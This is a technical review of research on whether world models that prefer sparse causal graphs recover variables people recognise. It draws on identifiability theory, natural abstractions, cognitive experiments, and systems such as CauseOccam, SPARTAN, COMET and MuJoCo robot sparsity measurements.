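Checking a variable against labels doesn't reveal leakage, because a shape variable that also encodes other information can still classify every shape correctly. But leakage can make an explanation of an agent's behaviour wrong. If a variable labelled "health" also encoded the distance to the nearest enemy, "the agent retreated because its health was low" could be false even if the variable had passed every accuracy test.

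Alignment also affects how many examples it takes to name the variables. If ten yes-or-no concepts are aligned with the machine's variables, changing each variable once is enough to match them. If the variables are instead an arbitrary invertible encoding of the concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching them could take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, examples. Volodin's hope of naming a variable from two examples therefore assumes that the variable is already aligned.

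### Concepts as directions

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover concepts rather than the whole true model. They start from the observation that large neural networks often represent concepts linearly. For example, moving in one direction through a network's internal space may correspond to more positive sentiment. They define a concept as a linear map A on the representation Z, and an observation has the concept with value b if AZ = b. For a one-dimensional concept such as redness, pictures with the same redness lie on a flat slice through the space.

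The learner receives one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as pictures selected for containing dark red objects. The filtering may be noisy. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n one-dimensional concepts are typically identifiable, up to order, shift and scale, from n + 2 datasets. This number doesn't depend on the size of the full representation. Identifying five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space takes about seven datasets, whereas most earlier theorems would require about 1,000.

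One condition is that, for every pair of concepts, some dataset selects on one but not the other. This closely resembles the rule for sparse actions. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, MCC ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

The definition doesn't distinguish human concepts from other combinations of variables, so three times the redness minus twice the size is as much a linear concept as redness. The human concepts come from the person who filters the data, and the theorem guarantees that the learner can recover what that person selected for. This is useful to someone who already knows which concepts they want, but it doesn't show that a learner would have arrived at those concepts by preferring sparse graphs.

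### Testing whether people can use a variable

In a behavioural test, people would try to name the variable, predict it and intervene with it. Naming alone would be too easy a test. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name the factors they extract from data and then treat them as real. In Everitt's example, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

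In a stricter test, one group sees examples with the variable's values and proposes a name for it. A second group sees only the name and uses it to rank new examples. If their ranking matches the variable, the name conveys something about it. To test prediction, people say how the variable will change after an event they haven't seen before. To test intervention, they try to raise the variable in a simulation without changing the other variables. Their scores are compared with their scores on a concept they already have, such as an object's height.

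This is the most direct of the three criteria because it needs no list of human concepts in advance. It is also the most expensive, and its result holds only for people like those who took part. The definition based on knobs still involves some of this expense, because Marconato and colleagues rely on user studies to determine which complicated relations between machine and human variables a person can follow.

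### Why different minds might share variables

The best general argument for expecting recovered variables to match human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth expects that in most physical systems, only a short summary of each part matters far away. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends on a single number, its angle of rotation. Similarly, if balls bounce in a closed box for long enough, chaos erases all usable information about where each one started, leaving only conserved quantities such as the total energy.

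If so, any mind that predicts distant effects has reason to learn these summaries, whatever its architecture. The summaries also allow a sparser causal graph, since a graph of gear angles needs edges only between gears that touch, while a graph of atoms needs a huge number. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into the claims that short summaries exist, that they are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind converge on them. The claim about human concepts is empirical, and Wentworth proposes to test it by computing the summaries in detailed simulations and checking whether people recognise them.

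Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the claim about convergence. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for all the dependence between the observations, a condition called mediation. Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he chose, if and only if she can also work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, a condition called redundancy.

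The proof is short. If both observations reveal Alice's variable, they share that information, and Bob's variable must contain it because Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each accounts for the dependence, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result also holds approximately.

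Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Two distant chunks have the same temperature, which can be measured from either one, and their molecular details are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell also cite word learning as everyday evidence of convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word.

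The theorem doesn't cover everything the proposal for agents needs, because variables that meet its conditions don't always exist, and when they do, they are unique only up to an invertible recoding. For example, if column and row together meet the conditions, so do the diagonal coordinates and the cell number. The theorem can therefore establish that two minds share the information about where the player is, but not that they divide it into the same variables.

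Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, gives a separate reason to expect a world model to be divided in a familiar way. An agent's planner and its quick habits both use its world model, so the contents need a stable format that every part of the agent can read. Ruthenis expects this need to produce distinct modules that people would recognise. The argument is plausible for a system with many parts that share knowledge, but a stable format need not be a human one, since two computers can exchange compressed files that no person can read. Ruthenis also concedes that the evidence for a single, unified world model is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

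### What people leave out of causal models

If people prefer simple causal models, a learner with a similar preference is more likely to learn the variables they use. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested whether people do prefer such models in six experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 450 people each read about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. The insect was the Bricofly, whose larvae sometimes develop blue wings. In one version, 85% of larvae developed them in a warm, humid tank, 70% in a warm, dry tank and 1% in a cold tank, whether humid or dry. Participants rated how good it would be for a summary to include claims such as "a warm tank causes blue wings" or the same claim about a warm, humid tank.

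To measure what the shorter claim leaves out, Kinney and Lombrozo calculate how much setting the causes reveals about the effect:

CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

Here q(c) is the probability of choosing setting c of the causes, and "do" means that an experimenter imposes that setting. Temperature and humidity together provide about 0.55 bits of information about wing colour, and temperature alone provides 0.54, so ignoring humidity loses about 0.01 bits.

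Across the three stories, when the omitted detail made no difference, people rated the shorter claim higher on average, and 36% strictly preferred it to a detailed claim like the one about the warm, humid tank. This share fell to 21% at a loss of 0.01 bits and to 10% at 0.06. Results were similar in a second experiment, where people rated the shorter claim before seeing the detailed ones. There, 39% preferred the shorter claim at no loss and 2% at 0.11 bits. People like compression, but the average preference was small even when the shorter claim lost no information, and modest losses reversed it.

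These experiments provide evidence about how much detail people keep, which supports a weaker conclusion than the proposal needs. Kinney and Lombrozo deliberately compare only nested descriptions, where one is a coarser version of the other. Column and row contain exactly the same information as the diagonal coordinates, so the experiments don't show which of these two pairs of axes people use.

### Why the variables might differ

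In philosophy, the problem of variable choice is to say what makes some variables appropriate and others unnatural when the data alone don't decide (Kinney and Lombrozo, following James Woodward). Woodward's criteria include proportionality, which favours causes described at the level most informative about when the effect will occur. If a pigeon pecks at all red targets, "scarlet" is needlessly specific, but if it pecks only at scarlet ones, "red" is too coarse. Stability, another criterion, favours causal relations that survive changes in background conditions. A mutation that causes dyslexia may stop people from learning to read, but this relation is relatively unstable because it is much weaker where schools offer help. Both criteria help in choosing among variables already under consideration, but neither guarantees that people would recognise the chosen variable.

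Goodman's colour "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards, makes the difficulty sharper. Sparsity partly resolves it. If an emerald stays green, its next colour depends only on its current colour. Described in terms of grue, the same emerald changes from grue to not grue on the date, so its mechanism needs an extra edge from a clock. But if all the data come from before the date, every green thing is also grue, and the data can't distinguish an encoder for green from an encoder for grue. The white shapes raise the same problem with position instead of time. An encoder that reports shape at the centre of the picture and a mixture of shape and position elsewhere passes every test at the centre.

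Which variable people prefer also depends on their purpose. In Kinney and Lombrozo's fourth experiment, people decided which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. One ingredient came in two types. One type helped 70% of patients, and the other helped 85% or 98%. When the pharmacy stocked anything that helped at least half of patients, people rated the claim about the ingredient as highly as the claim about the better type. When the threshold was 80%, they clearly preferred the claim about the type, even though the medicines were the same. More people failed the comprehension checks than passed them, but the pattern was similar when the researchers included everyone.

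In the sixth experiment, players of a game bought a note card about the strength of various remedies. Most took the detailed card when it cost no more than the short one. When it cost 20 coins extra, many switched to the short card, especially if the details made little difference. A second version of the experiment found the effect of cost but not of the details. A fixed penalty on edges doesn't reflect a person's purposes unless someone builds them into the learner's task. Values can also influence the choice of detail. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo point out that mentioning affluence in a claim about who buys bicycles can reveal how important the speaker thinks affluence is.

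People's senses and mental shortcuts limit their concepts as well. A colour-blind person may not distinguish two wavelengths that a camera records separately. *Constructing Causal Stories* (2026) doubts that people's mental models contain the full specification a physics simulator needs, with an exact mass, friction and elasticity for every object. Most tests define success as recovering all of a simulator's variables, which could therefore include some that people don't normally use. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected more broadly that languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical.

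Finally, people use several levels of detail at once. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* (The Brains Blog) contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with a claim about 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years. The same doctor might use both. In a model that contains both "smoker" and "number of cigarettes", the second variable fixes the first at the same moment, which the theorems on sparse graphs over time rule out. A learner that minimises edges would usually drop one of these variables, even if people need both.

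### Two balls and a car on a hill

Suppose two balls move along a line. The sum of their positions is twice their midpoint, and the difference is the gap between them. A causal graph of sums and differences can have fewer edges than a graph of the original variables, as with the two connected rooms, but here the new variables are also familiar. A driver, for example, watches the gap to the car in front more closely than either car's position on the map.

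Whether the recovered variables are aligned therefore depends on which knobs the person has. If each position has its own knob, the sum and difference are not aligned, because turning either knob changes both. If the knobs control the midpoint and the gap instead, the sum and difference are aligned and the positions are not. Marconato and colleagues also define a looser, block-wise alignment, which lets related concepts mix as long as a person can follow the result. They accept coordinates that have been rotated and rescaled, but not a mixture of nose shape and sky colour. They call whether concepts are compatible in this way "fundamentally a psychological issue", so we can't determine it by counting edges.

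Wentworth and Lorell's conditions do favour separate positions over the midpoint if the observations are two camera views of one ball, because either view reveals that ball's position but neither reveals the midpoint. But someone has to divide the observations by object first. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025), from a later series by Ruthenis, has a similar gap, since it treats learning abstractions as more or less solved once the variables they are defined over are given.

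A car in a valley, with one throttle, can be described by its distance and speed along the track. With short time steps, the next distance depends on the current distance and speed, and the next speed depends on the current distance (through the slope), speed and throttle, which gives five edges. Using horizontal position and horizontal velocity instead also gives five. Adding height and vertical velocity as separate variables raises the total to ten, so sparsity rules out the redundant description but not the horizontal one.

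The two five-edge descriptions look almost identical but are not aligned. Distance along the track always increases with horizontal position, so those two variables match, but the velocities don't. A car moving at 10 metres per second along the track has a horizontal velocity of 10 on the flat but only 5 on a 60-degree slope. Someone who thinks in terms of the speedometer would find that the learner's variable, horizontal velocity, also depends on where the car is, though a person watching on a flat screen might prefer it. Both velocities are ordinary human concepts, and the graph gives no reason to choose between them.

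### Temperature and ownership

Temperature is the most favourable case for natural abstractions. It replaces an enormous number of molecular variables, and people can name it, predict it and change it with a stove. But the argument from *Natural Latents* applies to a gas at equilibrium. In a pot heated from below, the top and bottom have different temperatures, so no single temperature can be read from both. Temperature also differs from what people feel by touch. At room temperature, metal feels colder than wood because it draws heat from the hand faster, so a learner could recover temperature exactly and still disagree with someone judging by touch.

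Ownership is harder to recover because a bicycle looks the same just before and just after a sale. An encoder given observations of only the bicycle can't recover its owner. Sparsity may help if the encoder also receives observations of people's behaviour. Suppose ten neighbours treat the bicycle according to who owns it. A model with an ownership variable needs one edge from that variable's past, one from sales, and ten to the neighbours' behaviour, or twelve in all. A model that instead has a variable for each neighbour's belief about the owner needs three edges per neighbour, or thirty in all. As long as everyone knows about every sale, both models predict equally well, so sparsity favours the one with the familiar concept of ownership.

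An ownership variable can replace people's separate beliefs about who owns the bicycle only while those beliefs agree. If one neighbour hasn't heard about the sale, ownership doesn't predict that neighbour's behaviour, but the neighbour's beliefs do. People would still say that the buyer owns the bicycle, because ownership also means being entitled to it. Training a learner only to predict behaviour does nothing to preserve that part of the meaning.

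### Unique, useful and familiar

These cases show why it matters to separate three claims about a recovered variable. The identifiability theorems establish that a variable is unique, but a variable can be unique even if nobody has a name for it.

Whether a variable is useful depends on the task. The gap between two cars helps with braking, while their separate positions help with finding them on a map. A useful variable may also be the wrong one from a person's point of view. In one counting experiment, a clock variable replaced a digit, presumably because it worked well enough for the learner's task.

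A variable is familiar if people can already name it, predict it and intervene with it. If natural abstractions exist, useful variables would tend to be familiar, because minds that need similar predictions would learn similar summaries. The link between usefulness and familiarity is strongest for physical quantities that many observers can measure, and weakest for the choice of axes and for concepts that depend on human rules. People can also become familiar with a variable later. They once had no concept of temperature separate from the feeling of heat, and some concepts that researchers have found in chess agents may be new to players but learnable. A short label and two examples would not be enough to explain an unfamiliar variable, because people would first have to learn the concept.

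## Experiments in small simulated environments

Volodin tested directly whether a preference for causal graphs with few edges leads to familiar variables. CauseOccam, the system in Volodin's thesis, learns the variables and the graph together from an agent's observations and actions. Later systems handle richer scenes, but their designers usually supply some of the variables.

### How CauseOccam chooses edges

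CauseOccam is the three-part world model described in the background section. It predicts each variable with a separate network, and masks limit each network's inputs. Volodin uses the name "reconstructor" for the part that turns variables back into an image.

Volodin gives every possible edge a probability and draws masks at random during training, because training cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones in small steps. An edge's probability rises or falls according to how much worse the predictions are when the edge is missing. Training minimises the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of edges. No probability can fall below 1%, so even a rejected edge is active about 50 times in a batch of 5,000 examples and can return if it proves useful.

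CauseOccam measures errors relative to the variance of whatever it predicts. A perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting the mean gives a score of 1. Without this normalization, the encoder could reduce the error just by outputting smaller numbers.

Two losses also measure prediction error. One compares the predicted variables with the encoder's output for the next image. The other compares the image reconstructed from the predicted variables with the actual next image. Volodin shows that neither loss works alone.

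Suppose training compares only the variables, and the encoder outputs x and 0.9x + 0.1y for a player in column x and row y. A model that predicts x perfectly and always predicts the average for y has no error on the first variable. If x and y are independent and vary equally, its squared error on the second is about 1.2% of that variable's variance. The model has learned nothing about how y changes, even though the encoder's output still contains that information. Comparing images reveals the failure because the predicted player appears in the wrong row.

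If training compares only the images, the model could predict every image correctly and still learn the wrong graph. On a 2 by 2 grid, it could add 10 to the column number when the agent presses one vertical button and subtract 10 when the agent presses the other, and use the row number in the same way for the horizontal buttons. The reconstructor can decode the button press from these out-of-range numbers, apply the move and draw the right image. In the graph, however, the vertical buttons would affect the column and the horizontal buttons would affect the row. Comparing the variables rules this out.

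The full problem is to

minimise Σ p_ij, subject to L_feat ≤ c₁, L_obs ≤ c₂ and L_rec ≤ c₃

where p_ij is the probability of an edge from input j to variable i. L_feat and L_obs are the two prediction losses, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing the current image. The alternative would be to add up the errors and the edges with fixed weights, but then someone has to guess how much error one edge is worth. With thresholds, training can adjust the weights itself by minimising

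Σ p_ij + λ₁(L_feat − c₁) + λ₂(L_obs − c₂) + λ₃(L_rec − c₃)

while each λ grows as long as its loss is above the threshold and shrinks once the loss is below it. Training therefore concentrates on accuracy first and removes edges later.

The thresholds for relative error have to be strict. For a variable with 20 equally likely values, Volodin's worst-case bound requires an error below about 0.0015 to ensure that at most 5% of predictions are off by more than one.

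### Coordinates, health and the missing keys

In the simplest test, Volodin gave the learner the five variables of a small artificial system, so it only had to find the edges. It found the correct graph in about three minutes.

On a 5 by 5 grid, CauseOccam also had to find the variables. It learned two, one affected by left and right and the other by up and down, which gives the six-edge graph of the column and row. The input was simpler than a screen image because this game supplies a separate black-and-white mask for each type of object. The encoder therefore received the player's position as a one-hot code, a grid with one marked cell, and converted it into two coordinates.

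Volodin identified the two variables from the arrows in the graph. The arrows are good evidence that the learner separated columns from rows, but not that its variables increase steadily across the grid, because a variable that numbered the columns in a scrambled order would have the same arrows.

The grid is the simplest version of a game called KeyChest. In the full game, the player's health falls at every step and food restores it, chests open only if the player has collected a key, and a button switches a lamp on and off. In a further run of about six hours, Volodin added the health bar to the input, and the learner recovered health as a variable. The thesis includes the correct graph of the full game for comparison, but reports no learned graph that includes keys or chests.

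Keys should be harder for this method to learn than coordinates. The player moves at almost every step but rarely opens a chest, so a model that ignores keys makes few mistakes. If its average error is below the threshold, the penalty on edges favours leaving keys out.

### The digit that became a clock

The most informative result comes from a counting task. The image shows five digits, and each of five buttons adds one to a different digit. The agent earns a reward when it increases the lowest digit. Volodin also shuffled the pixels in a fixed way, which makes the game hard for people to play.

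Volodin expected the learner to find the five digits and a graph with 24 edges. Each digit depends on its own previous value and its own button, which gives ten edges. The end of the episode depends on all five digits, which gives five more. The reward depends on the five digits and four of the buttons, which gives the other nine. Four buttons are enough because the agent presses exactly one button per step, so the fifth can be inferred from the others.

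After about seven and a half hours of training, the learner had found a correct graph with fewer edges. It represented four of the digits but replaced the fifth with a variable that tracked the number of steps so far, with an R² of 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect match. No information is lost, because every step adds one to some digit. The number of steps therefore equals the sum of the digits, and subtracting the other four gives the fifth.

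The step counter saves five edges. It goes up by one whichever button the agent presses, so it needs no edge from any button, while the missing digit needed one. The counter alone also determines when the episode ends, so one edge replaces five. This kind of graph needs 19 edges.

This is a success for the sparsity prior. Nobody told the learner about time, and it found a simpler correct description than the game's designer had in mind. The new variable, time, is also a familiar concept, and "the episode ended because time ran out" is a better explanation than one that lists five digits.

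The result is also a warning, because the designer's familiar variables were not the sparsest. Someone playing the unshuffled game would see five digits, each with its own button. In the learned graph, one of those buttons affects none of the variables, even though pressing it visibly changes a digit. In terms of the learned variables, that change has to be described as the total going up while the other four digits stay the same. If a designer can fail to predict the sparsest variables in a five-digit game, predicting them in a less familiar environment will be harder.

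The name "step counter" may also be inaccurate. The image contains no clock, so the encoder has to infer the time from the digits, presumably by adding them up. Elapsed time and the sum of the digits are different concepts that coincide in this game. If someone overwrote a digit without pressing a button, the two would differ, and the learned variable would probably follow the sum.

The counter's advantage depends on the rules as well. Suppose the agent could also press nothing, and the episode ended when the digits reached a certain total. The total would then depend on all five buttons. Both descriptions would need 25 edges, so sparsity would not favor either.

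### Where CauseOccam fails

Volodin reports that training sometimes fails to reach the required accuracy and sometimes gets stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere. This happened even in the small artificial system when the learner had to find a linear encoder as well as the edges. Some of the resulting graphs had more edges than necessary, which was a failure of the search rather than of the prior. Volodin also proves that the general problem is computationally hard.

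The method also needs tuning. In 140 trials on a two-digit version of the counting task, results got worse without the relative error measure, and also when the prediction networks weren't given the mask and so couldn't distinguish a missing input from a zero. Extra linear layers around the dynamics model made results worse on this task, but training on KeyChest was much slower without them. The thesis demonstrates that the method can work, but it shows only one learned graph for each main task and gives no success rate over repeated runs, so readers can't tell how often the method works.

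### Starting from known objects

CauseOccam draws an edge if one variable ever affects another. In a scene full of moving objects, almost any two could collide, so the graph has an edge between nearly every pair. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) instead look for a sparse graph in each state. For example, two billiard balls have an edge between them when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart.

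SPARTAN is a transformer, a type of network in which each item gathers information from the others through a mechanism called attention. Ordinary attention gives every item at least a little weight. SPARTAN makes each connection either open or closed, with a probability that depends on the current states of the two objects. Information can also travel indirectly through several layers, from A to C and then from C to B, so training counts the paths through the whole network:

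Ā = (A_L + I) ⋯ (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

Here A_l records the open connections in layer l, and I lets each object keep its own information. One object counts as a cause of another if at least one path connects them. Training minimises the expected number of paths while aiming for the same prediction error as a fully connected model. This is the same kind of constrained problem as in CauseOccam.

Lei and colleagues tested the system on a version of the video game Pong, on CREATE, a physics simulator in which balls interact with walls, ladders and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with a model that learns one fixed graph for all states. The fixed-graph model cannot handle the traffic recordings because the number of vehicles changes. SHD here is the average number of wrong edges, and prediction errors are comparable only within a row.

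| | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, prediction error | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Pong, SHD | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE, prediction error | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| CREATE, SHD | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic, prediction error | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Traffic, SHD | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

SPARTAN's graphs were much more accurate than the ordinary transformer's, and it predicted as well or nearly as well. The ordinary transformer does not produce a graph, so Lei and colleagues drew an edge wherever its attention exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest SHD, which favoured the transformer. SPARTAN also adapted well when the rules of a simulation changed, for example when gravity was switched off. After five example sequences, its error was often as low as if it had been told which change had occurred.

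These results support sparsity as a way to find edges, but they don't test whether it finds variables. In the two simulations, the researchers supplied the exact outline of every object and encoded each object separately. In the traffic experiment, the data already included the vehicles' positions, headings and speeds. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs objects that are already separated, and suggest training an encoder together with the sparse model in future work. The penalty also doesn't apply to structure within an object. In Pong, the model represents each object as a list of 32 numbers, and mixing the ball's horizontal and vertical positions within that list would not add an edge.

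In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) start with even more information. Their system, COMET, has access to the memory of the emulator that runs an Atari game and to a program that finds the objects on the screen. It searches for short equations that link the objects to values in memory, such as "the ball's height is this memory value minus 14". It then looks for an equation that updates each memory value it has used, and repeats this until the equations introduce no new values.

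COMET found the correct memory locations for the visible objects in Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a road, from about 8,000 steps of human play. Dillies and colleagues checked these locations against published notes on the games' memory. They tested other variables by changing their values. For instance, when they set what appeared to be the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved vertically.

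COMET's mistakes show how a preference for simplicity can select a false rule. The enemy paddle in Pong chases the ball, so the two usually have the same vertical speed. COMET concluded that the enemy copies the ball's speed, because this rule is shorter than the true one, in which the enemy moves down if the ball is below it. Changing the ball's speed by hand would distinguish the two rules, and Dillies and colleagues propose adding such interventions to the system. Counting causal edges wouldn't distinguish them, since each rule needs the enemy's position and one fact about the ball.

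In Freeway, COMET made the opposite kind of mistake by including a memory value that stays at −1 throughout play when a constant −1 would have worked. A penalty on edges would have prevented this mistake.

### Graphs with the same number of edges

In most games, researchers cannot vary the causal graph to see what makes it hard to learn. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two sets of games for this purpose. Both show blocks on a 5 by 5 grid in 50 by 50 pixel images. In the "physics" games, heavy blocks can push lighter ones, and a block's colour indicates its weight. In the "chemistry" games, changing one block's colour can change the colours of others, according to a graph that the experimenter chooses.

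One study compared four kinds of world model. Two had no built-in structure. The other two, a graph network and a modular network, represented objects separately. None of the four had a penalty on edges, so the study doesn't test the sparsity prior, but it shows which causal graphs are difficult for these models.

The number of edges was a poor predictor of how easily models learned a graph. A chain of five blocks, in which each affects the next, has four edges. So does a "collider", in which four blocks all affect the fifth. Models learned colliders much more easily, because changing a block in a collider affects at most one other, whereas a change at the start of a chain can affect all the rest. These effects happen immediately, so the chemistry games also violate the assumption, made in the theorems on sparse graphs over time, that no variable affects another within the same step.

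The modular network also predicted less accurately with more objects. In the physics games, it scored over 90 on measures of ten-step prediction with three objects, but only about 50 with five. Most models predicted these games fairly well, yet when an agent used them to move the blocks into a target arrangement, it usually did only slightly better than an agent acting at random, especially with more objects.

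Many networks contain no explicit graph to compare with the true one, so Ke and colleagues used predictions and task performance as indirect measures. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned one variable per object. Each action also specifies which object to change, which gives the network a strong hint.

### Attaching words to variables

Volodin hoped that once a learner had the right variables, a couple of examples would be enough to name them. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) connects learned variables to words differently. It builds on BISCUIT, which identifies variables from differences in how an agent's actions affect them, and describes the actions in sentences such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". Its environments are an 8 by 8 grid with cars, obstacles and traffic lights, and a simulated kitchen.

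With a million images of the grid and actions described in words, the learned variables matched the true ones with an R² of 0.990. Describing the actions by screen coordinates instead gave almost the same result, 0.987. Words helped more with only 15,000 images, when the R² was 0.60 with words and 0.55 with coordinates.

The names of the variables come from people. Gkountouras and colleagues use a small set of images labelled with the true values of quantities such as the blue car's position. A program finds which learned variables best predict each quantity and trains a predictor on them, and fixed rules usually turn the predictor's output into sentences. A fluent description is weak evidence of disentanglement, because the predictor may combine several learned variables and so can report the car's position correctly even if no single variable represents it.

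The system is still useful for planning. The 8-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 3 proposed actions and used the learned world model to predict their results. For comparison, the same language model predicted the results itself from a text description and two examples.

| | Learned world model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, correct prediction after 1 step | 95% | 39% |
| Grid, correct prediction after 8 steps | 76% | 0.5% |
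| Grid, success on 8-step plans | 42% | 6% |
| Kitchen, correct prediction after 1 step | 82% | 48% |
| Kitchen, success on 4-step plans | 44% | 11% |

The learned model had the advantage of training on many images of the same environment. Comparing it with an ordinary world model trained on the same images would better test whether the causal variables made the difference. The learned model also did worse than the language model at predicting what happens when the agent picks up an object in the kitchen (43% against 69%). Gkountouras and colleagues suggest this is partly because their model treats an object's three coordinates as independent, although they change together when someone moves it.

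COMET names the variables in its equations by giving the equations to the language model GPT-4o, which correctly labelled one memory value as the ball's vertical speed. This was a favourable case, because a programmer had already created a variable for that speed.

The five projects differ in how much of the answer their designers supplied and in how they checked the rest:

| | Supplied in advance | Checked against |
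|---|---|---|
| Volodin | Object masks on the grid, shuffled pixels in the counting task | The game's known variables and graph |
| Lei and colleagues | Separate objects | True graphs in simulations, human labels in traffic |
| Dillies and colleagues | Objects and the game's memory | Notes on the memory, effects of changing it |
| Ke and colleagues | Images, actions that specify an object | Predictions and task performance |
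| Gkountouras and colleagues | Images, actions in words, some labelled images | The simulator's true values and rules |

None of the five studies reports a test in which people tried to name, predict or change a learned variable. The traffic study comes closest, because people had labelled which vehicles matter to the driver. But these labels, which Lei and colleagues call subjective, concern the edges between vehicles, not whether people would recognise a learned variable. The counting task would suit a direct test. Researchers could teach one group the five digits and another group four digits and the step counter, then compare how well each group predicts what the buttons do.

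## Whether the assumptions hold beyond small environments

The environments so far have mostly been small, and in many of them a programmer wrote the rules that connect the variables. The proposal also requires larger environments to have sparse causal structure, and methods that work on data their developers did not generate.

### How sparse simulated robots are

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, measured the true dynamics of eight simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a set of physics simulations for training agents. The state variables are the simulator's own, such as joint angles and velocities.

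For each task, they computed the Jacobian of the simulator's step, the matrix of derivatives of each next state variable with respect to each current state variable and action. An edge is missing only if its entry is zero in every state. A zero in one state isn't enough, because the derivative of x² is zero at x = 0 even though x² depends on x.

Nobody can check every state, so Pandaram and colleagues collected a million steps per task from trained agents with some random noise in their actions. They treated any entry smaller than 10⁻¹² as zero and counted the entries that were zero at every step. Some of these might be non-zero in states the agents never reached, so the count is an upper limit on the number of missing edges.

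| Task | State variables | State entries always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 4 | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 (12%) |
| Cheetah, a running robot | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| Walker | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| Ball in cup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| Finger spinning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Finger turning an object to a target | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0 of 16 |

No action entry was always zero in any task, so every action affects every state variable at least some of the time.

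Absolute position may explain the counts of zeros. One of the cheetah's 18 variables is its distance along the track. Because the ground is the same everywhere, distance should affect only its own next value, which gives 17 zeros. The same goes for the walker. The swimmer moves in a plane, so it has two such coordinates with 15 zeros each. The reacher's base can turn freely, so the angle at the base should also affect only itself, which gives three zeros. The cart's position is an exception and has no zeros, perhaps because its track has ends. If this explanation is right, the only lasting sparsity in these tasks is that absolute position doesn't affect the other variables.

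The theorems on sparse graphs separate two variables through an action that affects one and not the other, and none of the eight tasks has such an action. Connections between variables over time would help slightly more. For the cheetah, the rule from Lachapelle and colleagues would isolate the distance along the track, but the other 17 variables all have the same connections, so the rule would not separate them from each other. The theorems also require each observation to determine the state, but a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

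### Whether other variables or time steps would be sparser

One reply is that the simulator's variables or time step hide a sparser structure. The time step can matter. The car in the valley had five edges when its next distance depended only on its current distance and speed. Many physics simulators instead update the speed first and use the new speed to move the car. The throttle then affects the distance within the same step, so the graph has all six possible edges, although the car hasn't changed. Shorter steps usually give effects less time to spread, but they make each change smaller and harder to detect in noisy data.

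Choosing different variables could also make the graph sparser. In a leg made of rigid links, a torque at the ankle can accelerate every joint at once. If we instead give each link its own position and velocity and treat the joints as stiff springs, each link responds only to its neighbours over a short enough time step. For a long chain of links this graph is much sparser, but people usually describe a leg by the angles of its hip, knee and ankle. If the sparsest description uses other variables, a learner that prefers few edges will choose those. With this reply, we can keep the claim that the environment is sparse, but we have to give up the claim that it is sparse in human variables.

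A better reply is that many of the edges may be weak. An influence of one part in a billion counts as an edge in this study, but a learner that tolerates small errors would drop it. The exact graph can be dense while a sparse approximation predicts almost as well, and we can't tell from the number of zeros how often this happens. But the identifiability theorems assume a perfect fit, so they don't guarantee that the best sparse approximation uses the right variables.

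### Sparsity that comes and goes

Pandaram and colleagues found sparsity that depends on the state. Some entries of the Jacobian are zero until the robot finger touches the object, then become non-zero. In the ball-in-cup task, where a string ties the ball to the cup, the Jacobian is sparser when the string is slack than when it is taut or the ball is in the cup. Many entries stayed zero or non-zero for several steps before switching.

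A fixed graph connects the finger to the object permanently, even if they touch only occasionally. Applying the theorems only to the moments without contact, when the finger and the object have separate dynamics, would require the learner to recognise those moments before it knew what the variables were. It would also break the assumption that every combination of values is possible, because some positions of the finger and object occur only when they touch.

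*Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) drops the assumption of one fixed graph and gives each regime its own. It aims to find which regimes exist, when each applies and what its graph is. But it focuses on regimes that depend on outside factors, such as ones that persist for a while. Contact is harder to handle because the robot's own movements cause it.

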